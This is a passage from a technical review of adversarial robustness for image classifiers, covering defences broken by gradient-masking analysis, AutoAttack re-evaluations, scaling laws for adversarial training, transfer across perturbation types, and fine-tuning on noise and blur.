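All five networks improved, but these scores are not robust accuracies, because half of each test set is clean images and the other half is attacked images computed once, before the retraining. The attacks on the digits must also have been very weak. The original network scored 97.7% overall, so it classified at least 95.4% of the attacked digits correctly, even if it made no mistakes on the clean ones. For each method of ordering the training images, Durán et al. kept whichever of 20 retrained networks scored best on the test set, which makes the results look somewhat better than they are.

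Such retraining may help with software testing, where the aim is to repair known failures. Durán et al. did not test the retrained networks against attacks computed after the retraining, which a white-box attacker would use.

### Defences that failed under stronger attacks

Gradient masking was also common in defences other than single-step adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted in 2018, all of whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the researchers' term for gradient masking caused by the design of the defence itself. The researchers defeated six of these completely and one partially.

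One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The row changes in jumps, so an attacker has no slopes to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran the network as designed to get its answer, but used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute the slopes. The defence's designers had combined the encoding with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. The new attack reduced this to 30%. Mądry and colleagues' network, without the encoding, kept 47% at the same budget. The network with the encoding did worse because its designers had trained it against a weak attack built specially for the encoding.

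Other defences randomly resized the image or switched off parts of the network. Athalye and colleagues overcame these by averaging the slopes over many random draws. A third group of defences first passed the image through a long computation meant to clean it, which made the slopes vanish or explode. One of these, PixelDefend, had a claimed accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10, which the new attacks cut to 9%.

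The claims held up for only two defences: cascade adversarial training, whose claims were modest, and PGD training. PGD training adds no component that interferes with the gradients. Its training attack also starts from a random point and takes several steps, so distorting the gradients right next to each image helps the network much less. Mądry and colleagues had already checked for gradient masking themselves, for example by testing whether an attack that ignores gradients does better than one that uses them, which should not happen if the gradients are informative.

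Croce and Hein's results allow the same check on later defences, because Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, uses no gradients. The table gives the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks under each attack: one by Mądry and colleagues, one by Zhang and Xu (2020), and one of two by Pang and colleagues (2020).

| Network | Originally reported | PGD, cross-entropy loss | PGD, logit-ratio loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four combined |
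|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

For Mądry and colleagues' network, the three gradient-based attacks give results within half a point of each other, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, does less damage, as expected. For the other two networks, Square Attack does more damage than PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss. This is a clear sign of gradient masking, which the logit-ratio loss overcomes.

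Croce and Hein's re-evaluation changed the ranking of defences. For 13 of 49 models without a random component, they measured robust accuracy more than ten points below the reported figure, and for eight of those the drop was more than thirty points. Of the 28 CIFAR-10 models in their main results tested at 8/255 or a nearly identical budget, only ten beat the 44.04% they measured for Mądry and colleagues' model. Eight others had originally reported higher accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' original 47.04%, but all eight fell below 44.04% in the re-evaluation. All nine further tests on defences with a random component gave lower accuracy than originally reported, seven of them by more than ten points. The most robust defences were variants of PGD training.

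Researchers still find gradient masking in newer work. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) reports that Li and colleagues (2025) found it in TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and penalty weight. Talluri also describes how Kassis and colleagues (2025) broke defences that clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, once they computed the gradients correctly. Another attack in the review, by Guo and colleagues, beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. AutoAttack scores are far more reliable than earlier ones, but they can still be too high.

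### From 44% to 75%

Later teams kept the basic PGD training procedure and changed other parts of the method. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) stopped training early. Carmon and colleagues (2019) added extra training data. Zekai Wang and colleagues (2023) used synthetic images from better image generators, and Peng and colleagues (2023) modified the network architecture. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, worked out how large the network and dataset should be for a given amount of computation. Amini and colleagues (2024) used the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues and added MeanSparse, a step after training that suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals.

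| Model | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.04% |
| Rice, Wong and Kolter | 53.42% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 59.53% |
| Zekai Wang and colleagues | 70.69% |
| Peng and colleagues | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% |
| Amini and colleagues | 75.28% |

The last figure was still the highest in Bunzel's 2026 count of the RobustBench leaderboard. None of the 98 models in that category dates from after 2024, so the record may have stood partly because of a lack of new entries. It is also far above the 98 models' average robust accuracy of 53.44%.

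Robust accuracy on ImageNet has risen similarly, from a lower start and at half the perturbation budget. Croce and Hein measured 27.6% at 4/255 for a 2019 model by Engstrom and colleagues, using 1,000 images. The most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's count, a large transformer called Swin-L with MeanSparse added, reaches 62.12%. Multi-step training can therefore work on ImageNet, even though Kurakin and colleagues failed with it.

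### Overfitting, data and size

Early stopping helps because adversarial training overfits badly. Robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising throughout training, but on new images it peaks and then falls. Rice, Wong and Kolter named this robust overfitting. Unlike in catastrophic overfitting, the training attack still produces useful adversarial examples and the network learns to resist the attack on the training images, but much of that resistance doesn't carry over to new images.

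They found that stopping near the peak helped about as much as most of the new training methods proposed up to then. Croce and Hein's independent measurements fit that claim, with the early-stopped network scoring 53.42% and TRADES 53.08% at almost the same budget. Some of the apparent progress in training methods may therefore have come from when each team happened to stop training.

More data addresses the cause of the problem, because a network can't memorise images that it sees only once. CIFAR-10 is too small to train a network without repeating images, so researchers began generating synthetic ones, and by 2023 they were using up to 50 million. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million for their most robust network, mixed seven to one with real images. A network they trained on synthetic images alone reached 71.7%, slightly above Peng and colleagues' earlier record.

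The quality of the synthetic images matters as well as their number. Bartoldson and colleagues measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. Their seven sets of synthetic images had FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. With poorer images, overfitting began sooner and additional data helped less.

Larger networks benefit more from adversarial training. Kurakin and colleagues found that robustness to single-step attacks rose steadily with the size of an adversarially trained network. Zekai Wang and colleagues' network had 267 million weights. Progress has been much slower in small networks. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares methods on PreActResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights. AWP, a method from 2020, scores 50.09% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and SOVR, from 2023, scores 49.40%. On CIFAR-100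 they score 25.16% and 24.30% respectively. Two methods are a small sample, but these results suggest that larger networks and more data account for much of the rise in the record.

### How far scale can go

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of one type of network, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of different quality. Their main formula is

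L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the dataset grows, while E is the loss that remains no matter how large both become. In the full version of the formula, B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

According to the fit, when the synthetic images are good, the network and the dataset should grow at nearly the same rate. With ten times the computation, the best choice is about three times as many weights and a little over three times as many images. By this rule, the record-holders of 2023 used too large a network and too little data.

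Bartoldson and colleagues tested the recommendation by training a 79-million-weight network with about as much computation as Zekai Wang and colleagues had used. It reached 71.59%, almost a percentage point more than Wang and colleagues' network, which was over three times as large. The formula also predicted the losses of runs on two sets of synthetic images that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out when fitting it. The formula therefore works well within the range of the experiments.

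Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. Training the group's most robust network took somewhat more than 10²¹ operations.

The exact height of the plateau is uncertain. The forecast extrapolates almost a billion times beyond the largest experiment and assumes a quality of synthetic data that nobody has produced. A second formula gives a similar remaining loss, 0.52 compared with 0.48, but Bartoldson and colleagues fitted it to largely the same runs, so the agreement is weak evidence. All the runs also used one family of networks and one training recipe. The slow improvement before the plateau is better supported, because it appears in the experiments themselves.

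*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2023), a smaller study from the same period, reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Its predictions do not account for the quality of synthetic images, which affects both the rate of improvement and the final level in Bartoldson and colleagues' results.

### Attacked images that no longer show their class

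A plateau below 100% could mean that networks of this kind can't become fully robust, or that some of the test images have no right answer once attacked. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their network, which was 73.71% accurate under attack, had got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can process images, classified each one. The three people also rated their confidence as high or low, and later classified the clean versions of the same images.

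The raters were on average 25 points less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean ones. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the correct label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else, such as a horse that now looked like another animal. The other invalid images showed nothing clear.

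The assumption that a change within 8/255 can't alter what a picture shows therefore fails for about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set. If people classified all of the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the plateau in the scaling law. The match is suggestive, but the plateau is a forecast for future networks under attack, while the 90.46% figure describes how people respond to images designed to fool one existing network. An attack designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further.

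The practical ceiling of this benchmark therefore seems to be around 90–93%, and a network that scored much higher would have to give labels that people looking at the same images would dispute. This ceiling explains only part of the current shortfall. Without the 727 invalid images, the estimate for people rises to 96.46%, while Bartoldson and colleagues' network scores 79.49%, so it still fails on about one in five attacked images whose class people can recognise.

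Only three raters, all from one research team, judged which images were invalid, and another panel would classify some of them differently. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark, but AutoAttack computes new images for every network it tests, so a list drawn up for one network may not suit the next. The share of invalid images could also grow as networks become more robust, because Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones.

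## Does the protection extend to attacks not used in training?

The scores in the previous section come from attacks with the same norm as those used in training, and usually the same budget. A real attacker can change the image more than the defender planned for, spread the change differently across the pixels, rotate or shift the picture, or alter its colours. Adversarial training usually makes a model more robust to such attacks than ordinary training does, but the benefit ranges from almost nothing to most of what training on the new attack would give.

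### Larger budgets

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 several times, each time with a different l-infinity budget. They then tested every copy with 20-step PGD at all the budgets:

| Training budget | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
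| 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

Hou and Liu's figures support a milder claim than their conclusion that robustness learned at one budget carries over poorly to others. Protection fades gradually above the training budget, and even the model trained at 1/255 gets a fifth of its answers right at 8/255, where the standard model gets none right. A large training budget also covers all smaller ones, since any change within 4/255 is also within 8/255. The model trained at 8/255 does as well at 4/255 as the model trained for that budget, and its wider protection lowers accuracy mainly on clean and lightly attacked images.

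Adversarial training stops protecting a model when the attack budget is far above the training budget. Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2024), in *Not So Robust after All*, tested an l-infinity-trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with five-step PGD. Its accuracy was 68.3% at a budget of 0.025, about 6/255, and 5.2% at 0.25, which is worse than guessing among ten classes. But an attacker who can move every colour value by a quarter of its range can wipe out much of what the picture shows, so this collapse is weak evidence about the defence.

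### Other norms

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tested two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models against twelve kinds of attack. The table gives a selection:

| Attack | Model trained on l2 (0.5) | Model trained on l-infinity (8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 91.08% | 85.53% |
| l2 | 70.02% | 59.36% |
| l-infinity | 29.38% | 50.98% |
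| JPEG (changes made in the compressed image) | 64.22% | 54.02% |
| elastic (smooth stretching) | 45.13% | 51.00% |
| StAdv (small local warps) | 0.79% | 6.34% |
| ReColor (colour shifts) | 33.69% | 56.27% |
| the worst of all twelve, chosen for each image | 0.10% | 1.31% |

The l-infinity-trained model holds up well against l2 attacks, only about 11 points behind the model trained on them, while the l2-trained model loses far more against l-infinity attacks. The difference in attack budgets could explain most of this asymmetry. Garaev and colleagues measured the l2 size of l-infinity attacks with a budget of 0.03. If such an attack changes all 3,072 colour values by the full amount, its l2 size is 0.03 × √3,072, or about 1.66, more than three times the usual l2 budget of 0.5. An l2-trained model under an l-infinity attack therefore faces changes that are both different in kind from those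 it trained on and much larger. Garaev and colleagues instead interpret their results as a sign that l-infinity attacks are harder to resist.

Attacks measured in the l1 norm are a greater problem for l-infinity training, because they can concentrate a large change on a few pixels. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained one CIFAR-10 model on l-infinity attacks at 4/255 and another on l1 attacks at 2,000/255, enough to push about eight colour values from one end of their range to the other. How far the protection extended depended a good deal on the training attack. The l-infinity model scored 71.0% on its own attack and, going by the average they report, about 19% under l1. The l1 model scored 66.2% on its own attack and 53.4% under l-infinity, where the standard model scored zero.

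### Rotations, warps and colours

The protection fails most clearly against rotations and shifts. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker rotate each image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels, trying the possible combinations. Under this attack, their standard model classified 5.9% of images correctly, and the model trained on l-infinity attacks did hardly better, at about 9%. A third model, trained on rotations and shifts, reached about 83% against them but 0.0% against l-infinity attacks. The StAdv row above shows the same weakness against small warps, which barely change how a picture looks but can change individual pixels by much more than 8/255.

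Colour shifts are less of a problem. The l-infinity model kept 56% accuracy under the ReColor attack, more than under the attack it was trained on. However, the two attacks differ in strength, and the comparison has no standard model as a baseline.

### How much carries over on average

A fairer comparison has to allow for how strong each attack is. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a score that does this in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. For each attack, they added up a model's accuracy at six attack sizes, divided by the best accuracy they could get at those sizes by training on that attack, and multiplied by 100. A model that scores 100 is as accurate against the attack as one trained on it. They then averaged the scores over six attacks that their l-infinity and l2 models had not trained on: l1, elastic, JPEG, and three in which the attacker tunes fog, snow or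 a striped texture to fool the model.

The models were ResNet-50s trained on 100 ImageNet classes:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score on l-infinity | Average score on the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| l-infinity, 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| l-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| l-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
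| l2, best budget | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Every adversarially trained model in the table beats the standard one on attacks it never saw in training. L-infinity training at 4/255 tripled the score, and training at only 1/255 more than doubled it while lowering clean accuracy by half a point. Kang and colleagues still conclude that existing defences give "little robustness to unforeseen attacks", because the scores remain far below 100 and because larger l-infinity training budgets, beyond about 8/255, raised the score on l-infinity attacks but lowered it on the others. The tests were also fairly easy, since the attacker had to produce one particular wrong class chosen at random.

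Training harder against one attack can also weaken protection against others. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, an earlier experiment on the same 100 classes, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained models against elastic stretching. Raising the training budget above a certain point improved accuracy against strong stretching but lowered it against all four other attack types. They also found that l2 training did slightly worse than l-infinity training against l-infinity attacks and better against all the others, which fits the later scores.

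### Why resisting one attack can mean failing against another

Tramèr and Boneh proved that in some settings no model can resist two attacks at once. They used a deliberately simple classification task, taken from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues. Each input has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two sorts of clue:

- x₀ is a single strong clue. It equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
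- x₁ to x_d are many weak clues. Each is a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on yη, where η is tiny (a constant divided by √d).

Suppose p₀ is 95%, there are 10,000 weak clues, and η is 0.02. One sensible rule is to follow the strong clue. Another is to add up the weak clues and answer with the sign of the total, which averages 200 in the direction of the label with a standard deviation of 100. An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.04 can change every clue slightly, while an l1 attacker with a budget of 2 can change one clue a lot.

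| Rule | No attack | l-infinity, 0.04 | l1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| trust the strong clue | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| add up the weak clues | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

The l-infinity attacker barely changes the strong clue but shifts the sum of the weak clues from +200 to −200. The l1 attacker flips the strong clue but changes that sum by at most 2.

Even a cleverer rule has an error rate of at least 50% averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than giving the same answer every time. The l-infinity attacker can raise every weak clue by 0.04 on inputs of class −1, and the l1 attacker can flip the strong clue on inputs of class +1. Both groups then have a strong clue that usually equals −1 and weak clues centred on +0.02. Because the two groups follow exactly the same distribution, no rule can tell them apart, and any rule that gets more of one group right gets more of the other wrong.

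A second theorem covers l-infinity attacks and rotations or shifts. Here the clues lie on a grid, and the attacker can move the strong one to any of N positions, for example 49 if the picture can shift by up to three pixels in each direction. A model that relies on the strong clue loses that clue when it moves. If the model instead ignores those positions, it has only the weak clues left, and l-infinity attacks overwhelm them. The average error is at least 50% minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N.

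Tramèr and Boneh point out that such distributions are much simpler than real data. The theorems show that a conflict is possible because the two attacks damage different evidence, but experiments are needed to measure how severe it is for photographs. Tramèr and Boneh trained models on two attacks together, using whichever attack raised the loss more for each image. Without a conflict, such a model could do as well under the worse of the two attacks as the weaker of two specialist models, each trained and tested on one attack.

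| Data and attacks | Limit without a conflict | Trained on both attacks | Same model, attacks blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity and l1 | 66.2% | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity and rotation/shift | 71.0% | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MNIST, l-infinity and rotation/shift | 91.4% | 83.8% | 62.6% |

The second and third columns show a loss of five to eight points, much milder than the total conflict in the simple task. On real images, one model can resist both attacks reasonably well if its training includes both. However, in the last column the attacker applies a weaker version of each attack to the same image, and for rotations combined with l-infinity changes this lowers accuracy by a further 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on MNIST.

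Training against three norms on MNIST worked much less well, partly because of gradient masking. Most pixels in MNIST's digit images are black, and a network can resist l-infinity attacks by ignoring all pixel values below a threshold. An l1 or l2 attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so PGD has nothing to follow toward those changes. Attacks that use only the model's predictions do find them, and they cut the jointly trained model's accuracy to about 52%. PGD training had held up well in the earlier tests for gradient masking, but those tests used the same norm as the training.

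### Two recent measurements

In Talluri's evaluation of ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, all trained for l-infinity attacks, average accuracy over several kinds of attack was 12.3 points below l-infinity accuracy, and accuracy under the worst kind was 23.5 points below. These figures are weak evidence of the drop's size, because Talluri lists five l-infinity budgets, five l2 budgets and four l1 budgets without stating which of them enter the averages, and gives no table of accuracy by norm. Raising the l1 budget alone would make the drop as large as one liked. The paper also uses the figure of 23.5 for three different quantities: the average drop over ten models, the drop for one leading model, and, in the abstract, the gap between average and worst case, which is 11.2 in the results. The finding that l-infinity-trained models are least robust to l1 attacks does agree with Tramèr and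 Boneh's.

Talluri also describes a larger 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues, which tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Under the worst attack, the models did worse than random guessing. The table of twelve attacks above shows how this can happen even when a model does fairly well on average. The l-infinity model averages 48.7% over the twelve attacks, but an attacker who can choose any of them fools it on almost every image.

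The second measurement used patterns laid over the image. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a NeurIPS 2025 study of 36 vision models, reports that fine-tuning ResNet-50s made them more resistant to patterns with a new structure but not to patterns in new colours. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a longer account of the work, describes the patterns as grids of polygons. The fine-tuned models were still more resistant when the number of sides, the spacing, the number of nested shapes or the angle changed. On one pattern of triangles, the attack succeeded 3.3 times as often against the original network as against the worst of the fine-tuned ones. The study calls this adversarial fine-tuning, but it is closer to distortion fine-tuning because the patterns are not recomputed against the model as PGD attacks are. The results suggest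 that a network can learn a family of shapes from a few examples, but only in the colours it saw during fine-tuning.

### Training on more attacks

One response is to include more attacks in training. Tramèr and Boneh's method computes every attack for every image, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merged the norms into a single attack. At each step, it computes the best move under each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most, so one attack can mix several kinds of step. The aim is a model that resists attacks under all the included norms. Their comparison with Tramèr and Boneh's models is not quite fair, because they used the published scores for those models and ran their own attacks without repeated random starts, whereas Tramèr and Boneh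 report using 20 random starts on CIFAR-10. The method also covers only norms the defender has thought of, and leaves out rotations.

To handle attacks with unknown perturbation budgets, Hou and Liu train a single network on a range of budgets and give it the budget as an extra input. A small added module uses this number to adjust the network's internal signals and increases the number of weights by 4.6%. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, this network is more accurate than each network trained for a single budget, when both are tested at that budget, except on clean images. Its accuracy is 93.85% on clean images and 45.16% at a budget of 8/255.

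But a defender rarely knows the attacker's budget. If the network's budget input is set to zero and the attack is at 8/255, accuracy is 11.68%. The fairer test keeps the input at 8/255 throughout. Clean accuracy is then 87.44%, and accuracy averaged over the five test budgets is 73.1%, a modest gain over the 69.8% for ordinary adversarial training at 8/255. The advantage doesn't hold on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, where the larger of the two networks tested scored 21.82% at 8/255 and the specialist scored 39.61%. The "unseen" budgets, such as 5/255, all lie between budgets used in training, so the tests show interpolation but don't cover stronger attacks.

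A third approach accepts that new attacks will appear and updates the model when they do. Dai and colleagues started with a CIFAR-10 model trained on l2 attacks and fine-tuned it for ten epochs on each new attack in turn. Used alone, each round undid part of the previous one:

| Stage | l2 | StAdv | l-infinity | ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained on l2 | 69.70% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% |
| fine-tuned on StAdv | 45.45% | 54.50% | 6.09% | 41.98% |
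| then on l-infinity | 70.53% | 11.17% | 41.63% | 63.46% |
| then on ReColor | 66.47% | 3.93% | 29.60% | 69.03% |

After three updates, the model was nearly as vulnerable to warps as at the start. Dai and colleagues test two remedies. The first, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2022 for l1 and l-infinity attacks, keeps training on the old attacks and samples each more often when the model's errors on it are high. The second, which Dai and colleagues propose, penalises the distance between the network's logits for a clean image and for its attacked version. They prove that the gap between a model's losses under two attacks is at most a multiple of the sum of these distances, plus a term for sampling error. Keeping the distances small therefore limits how much more one attack can raise the loss than another.

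| Strategy for all four attacks | Clean | Average | Worst attack per image | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| training from scratch on the worst attack | 84.30% | 54.18% | 37.44% | 61.1 |
| fine-tuning on the worst known attack | 83.64% | 57.71% | 36.02% | 26.8 |
| fine-tuning with both remedies | 87.62% | 58.85% | 34.92% | 26.9 |

Fine-tuning cuts training time by more than half but loses one to three points of worst-case accuracy. Compared with simply fine-tuning on the worst known attack, the two remedies add about four points of clean accuracy and make later updates faster (the last one took 3.4 hours instead of 8.5), but they don't improve worst-case accuracy. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch gave better results than fine-tuning.

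The penalty's most striking effect is on attacks not used in training. Adding it to the initial l2 training raised accuracy under StAdv from 2.08% to 48.23% and under ReColor from 44.94% to 65.46%. Clean accuracy fell by less than two points, and training time doubled. Dai and colleagues ran both attacks with only 20 gradient steps, so given the history of gradient masking, a gain this large should also be tested with attacks that need no gradients. Against their wider set of twelve attacks, a weaker version of the penalty raised accuracy under the worst attack only from 0.10% to 5.94%. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) adds that stronger penalties of this kind reduce clean accuracy further, and that researchers still have little idea which new attacks a given defence will cover.

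### Attacks made on robust models

For black-box attackers, who compute their images on a substitute network, adversarially trained networks turn out to be very good substitutes. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, computed attacks on small ImageNet models and tried them on larger ones, using both adversarially trained and standard versions of each. The table gives the average accuracy of the target models:

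| Attack computed on | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| adversarially trained models | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| standard models | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Adversarial training helps against attacks made using standard models, as the second row shows. But robust models do worse than standard ones against attacks made using other robust models, both within and across the two main families of vision network. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar features, so an attack on those features works on many networks.

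The attacks used a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet, so the result may overstate the danger from smaller perturbations. It still undermines black-box tests that use only normally trained substitute networks. Mądry and colleagues used such a test when they reported 86.0% accuracy against attacks from a normally trained copy of their network. An attacker could do better by first training a robust network.

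### A known attack in a new form

Adversarial training has also been tested in the board game Go, where attacks aren't defined by a perturbation norm or budget. An opponent can lure KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, into forming a ring-shaped group of stones and then capture the whole group. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) examined versions retrained to resist this attack, some on hand-built positions and some over repeated rounds against newly trained attackers. The retraining worked against attackers the program had already met, but new attackers trained against the updated versions beat them. Most of the new attackers won with variations on the same ring strategy.

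## What does fine-tuning on a single distortion achieve?

Distortion fine-tuning is much simpler than adversarial training. Noise and blur don't depend on the model, so a short program can apply them to any training image, and a training step takes about as much computation as an ordinary one. The method recovers much of the accuracy lost to the chosen distortion, usually with little loss of clean accuracy. Its effect on other distortions ranges from slight harm to large gains.

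### The procedure and the clean half

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, describe a typical procedure. They started with VGG16, a 16-layer network already trained on ImageNet, and first tuned it on clean images from the dataset they wanted to classify. They then tuned one copy for Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel value by a random amount, and another for Gaussian blur, which mixes each pixel with its neighbours. Each batch of 32 training images went through three steps:

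1. Leave half of the images clean.
2. For each of the others, draw a distortion strength at random and apply it. For noise, the standard deviation lies between 0 and 100 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. For blur, it lies between 0 and 10 pixels.
3. Update the weights in the usual way, with the correct labels for all 32 images.

The random draws expose the network to the whole range of distortion strengths. Dodge and Karam used a low learning rate of 0.001 to keep the weights close to their pretrained values. They used a rate ten times higher only for the last layer, which they had replaced to suit the new classes. They ended training when the loss on held-out images stopped falling.

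The clean half of the training images keeps the network from forgetting ordinary pictures. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, measured this effect by tuning VGG16 on ImageNet images with defocus blur, which spreads each point of the picture into a disc. They report top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five best guesses. The original network scored 90.88% on sharp images and 60.97% on images blurred with a disc of radius 8 pixels. After tuning on a mix of sharp and blurred images, it scored 91.03% on sharp images and 87.88% on blurred ones. After tuning on blurred images alone, it scored 16.10% on sharp images and 88.43% on blurred ones. Leaving out the sharp images therefore improved accuracy on blurred images by about half a point but reduced it on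 sharp images by about 75 points.

Sharp images don't have to make up half the mix. In another run, Vasiljevic and colleagues mixed sharp images with four strengths of blur in equal parts, so only a fifth of the images were sharp, and accuracy on sharp images fell by just 0.3 points. The loss on sharp images was larger in some other settings. When they enlarged the images to twice the size before tuning and testing, accuracy fell by 2.9 points. They also tuned a network for segmentation, the task of giving every pixel a class. Its score on heavily blurred images rose from 23.1% to 43.0%, while its score on sharp ones fell from 70.0% to 68.2%.

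Gentler tuning can also protect clean accuracy. In *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhou, Song and Cheung (2017) tuned only the first three layers of AlexNet, with a tiny learning rate and 50,000 ImageNet images. They added mild motion blur, defocus blur and noise to every image, each at a random strength. These distortions had raised the network's error rate from 42.9% to 53.1%. Tuning cut it to 47.7%, undoing about half of the increase, and left the error rate on clean images at 42.9%.

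### Noise, blur and both together

Dodge and Karam tested their VGG16 copies at ten strengths of each distortion and plotted accuracy against strength. Their score is the area under this curve, scaled so that 1.00 means perfect accuracy at every strength. It is roughly the average accuracy over the whole range. On Caltech101, a set of photographs of 101 kinds of object, the results were:

| VGG16 tuned on | Noise | Blur | Average of the two |
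|---|---|---|---|
| clean images only | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| noise | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| blur | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| noise and blur | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The same pattern appeared on three other datasets. Tuning on noise or blur raised the score on that distortion by 0.20 to 0.39 but changed the score on the other by at most 0.05. Noise and blur are a demanding pair for this test because noise adds fine detail to a picture and blur removes it.

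In Dodge and Karam's experiments, the network fine-tuned on both noise and blur scored higher on average across the two distortions than the networks fine-tuned on only one, on all four datasets. It sometimes scored lower on a distortion than the network tuned only on that distortion, but by at most 0.05. It had also seen each distortion half as often, because noise and blur each made up only a quarter of the batch. These results support a much weaker claim than Dodge and Karam's conclusion that networks can adapt to one type of distortion but not to several at once.

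Dodge and Karam also combined the clean, noise and blur networks in a mixture of experts. A small gating network assigns each expert a weight based on the picture, with the weights adding up to 1, and the final probabilities are the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. Roughly equal weights work best on lightly distorted pictures, while on heavily distorted ones most of the weight should go to the matching expert. On Caltech101, the mixture scored 0.80 on noise and 0.72 on blur. On the four datasets, its average over the two distortions was 0.02 to 0.05 higher than the jointly tuned network's. This gain is modest given that the mixture has about three times as many parameters, and it has no expert for distortions its designers did not anticipate.

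Dodge and Karam removed most of the extra weights by sharing the experts' later layers. With 164 million weights instead of 405 million, this version scored 0.77 on Caltech101, slightly above the full mixture's 0.76. A similar-sized version that shared the experts' early layers scored 0.60.

### Networks trained on distortions from the start

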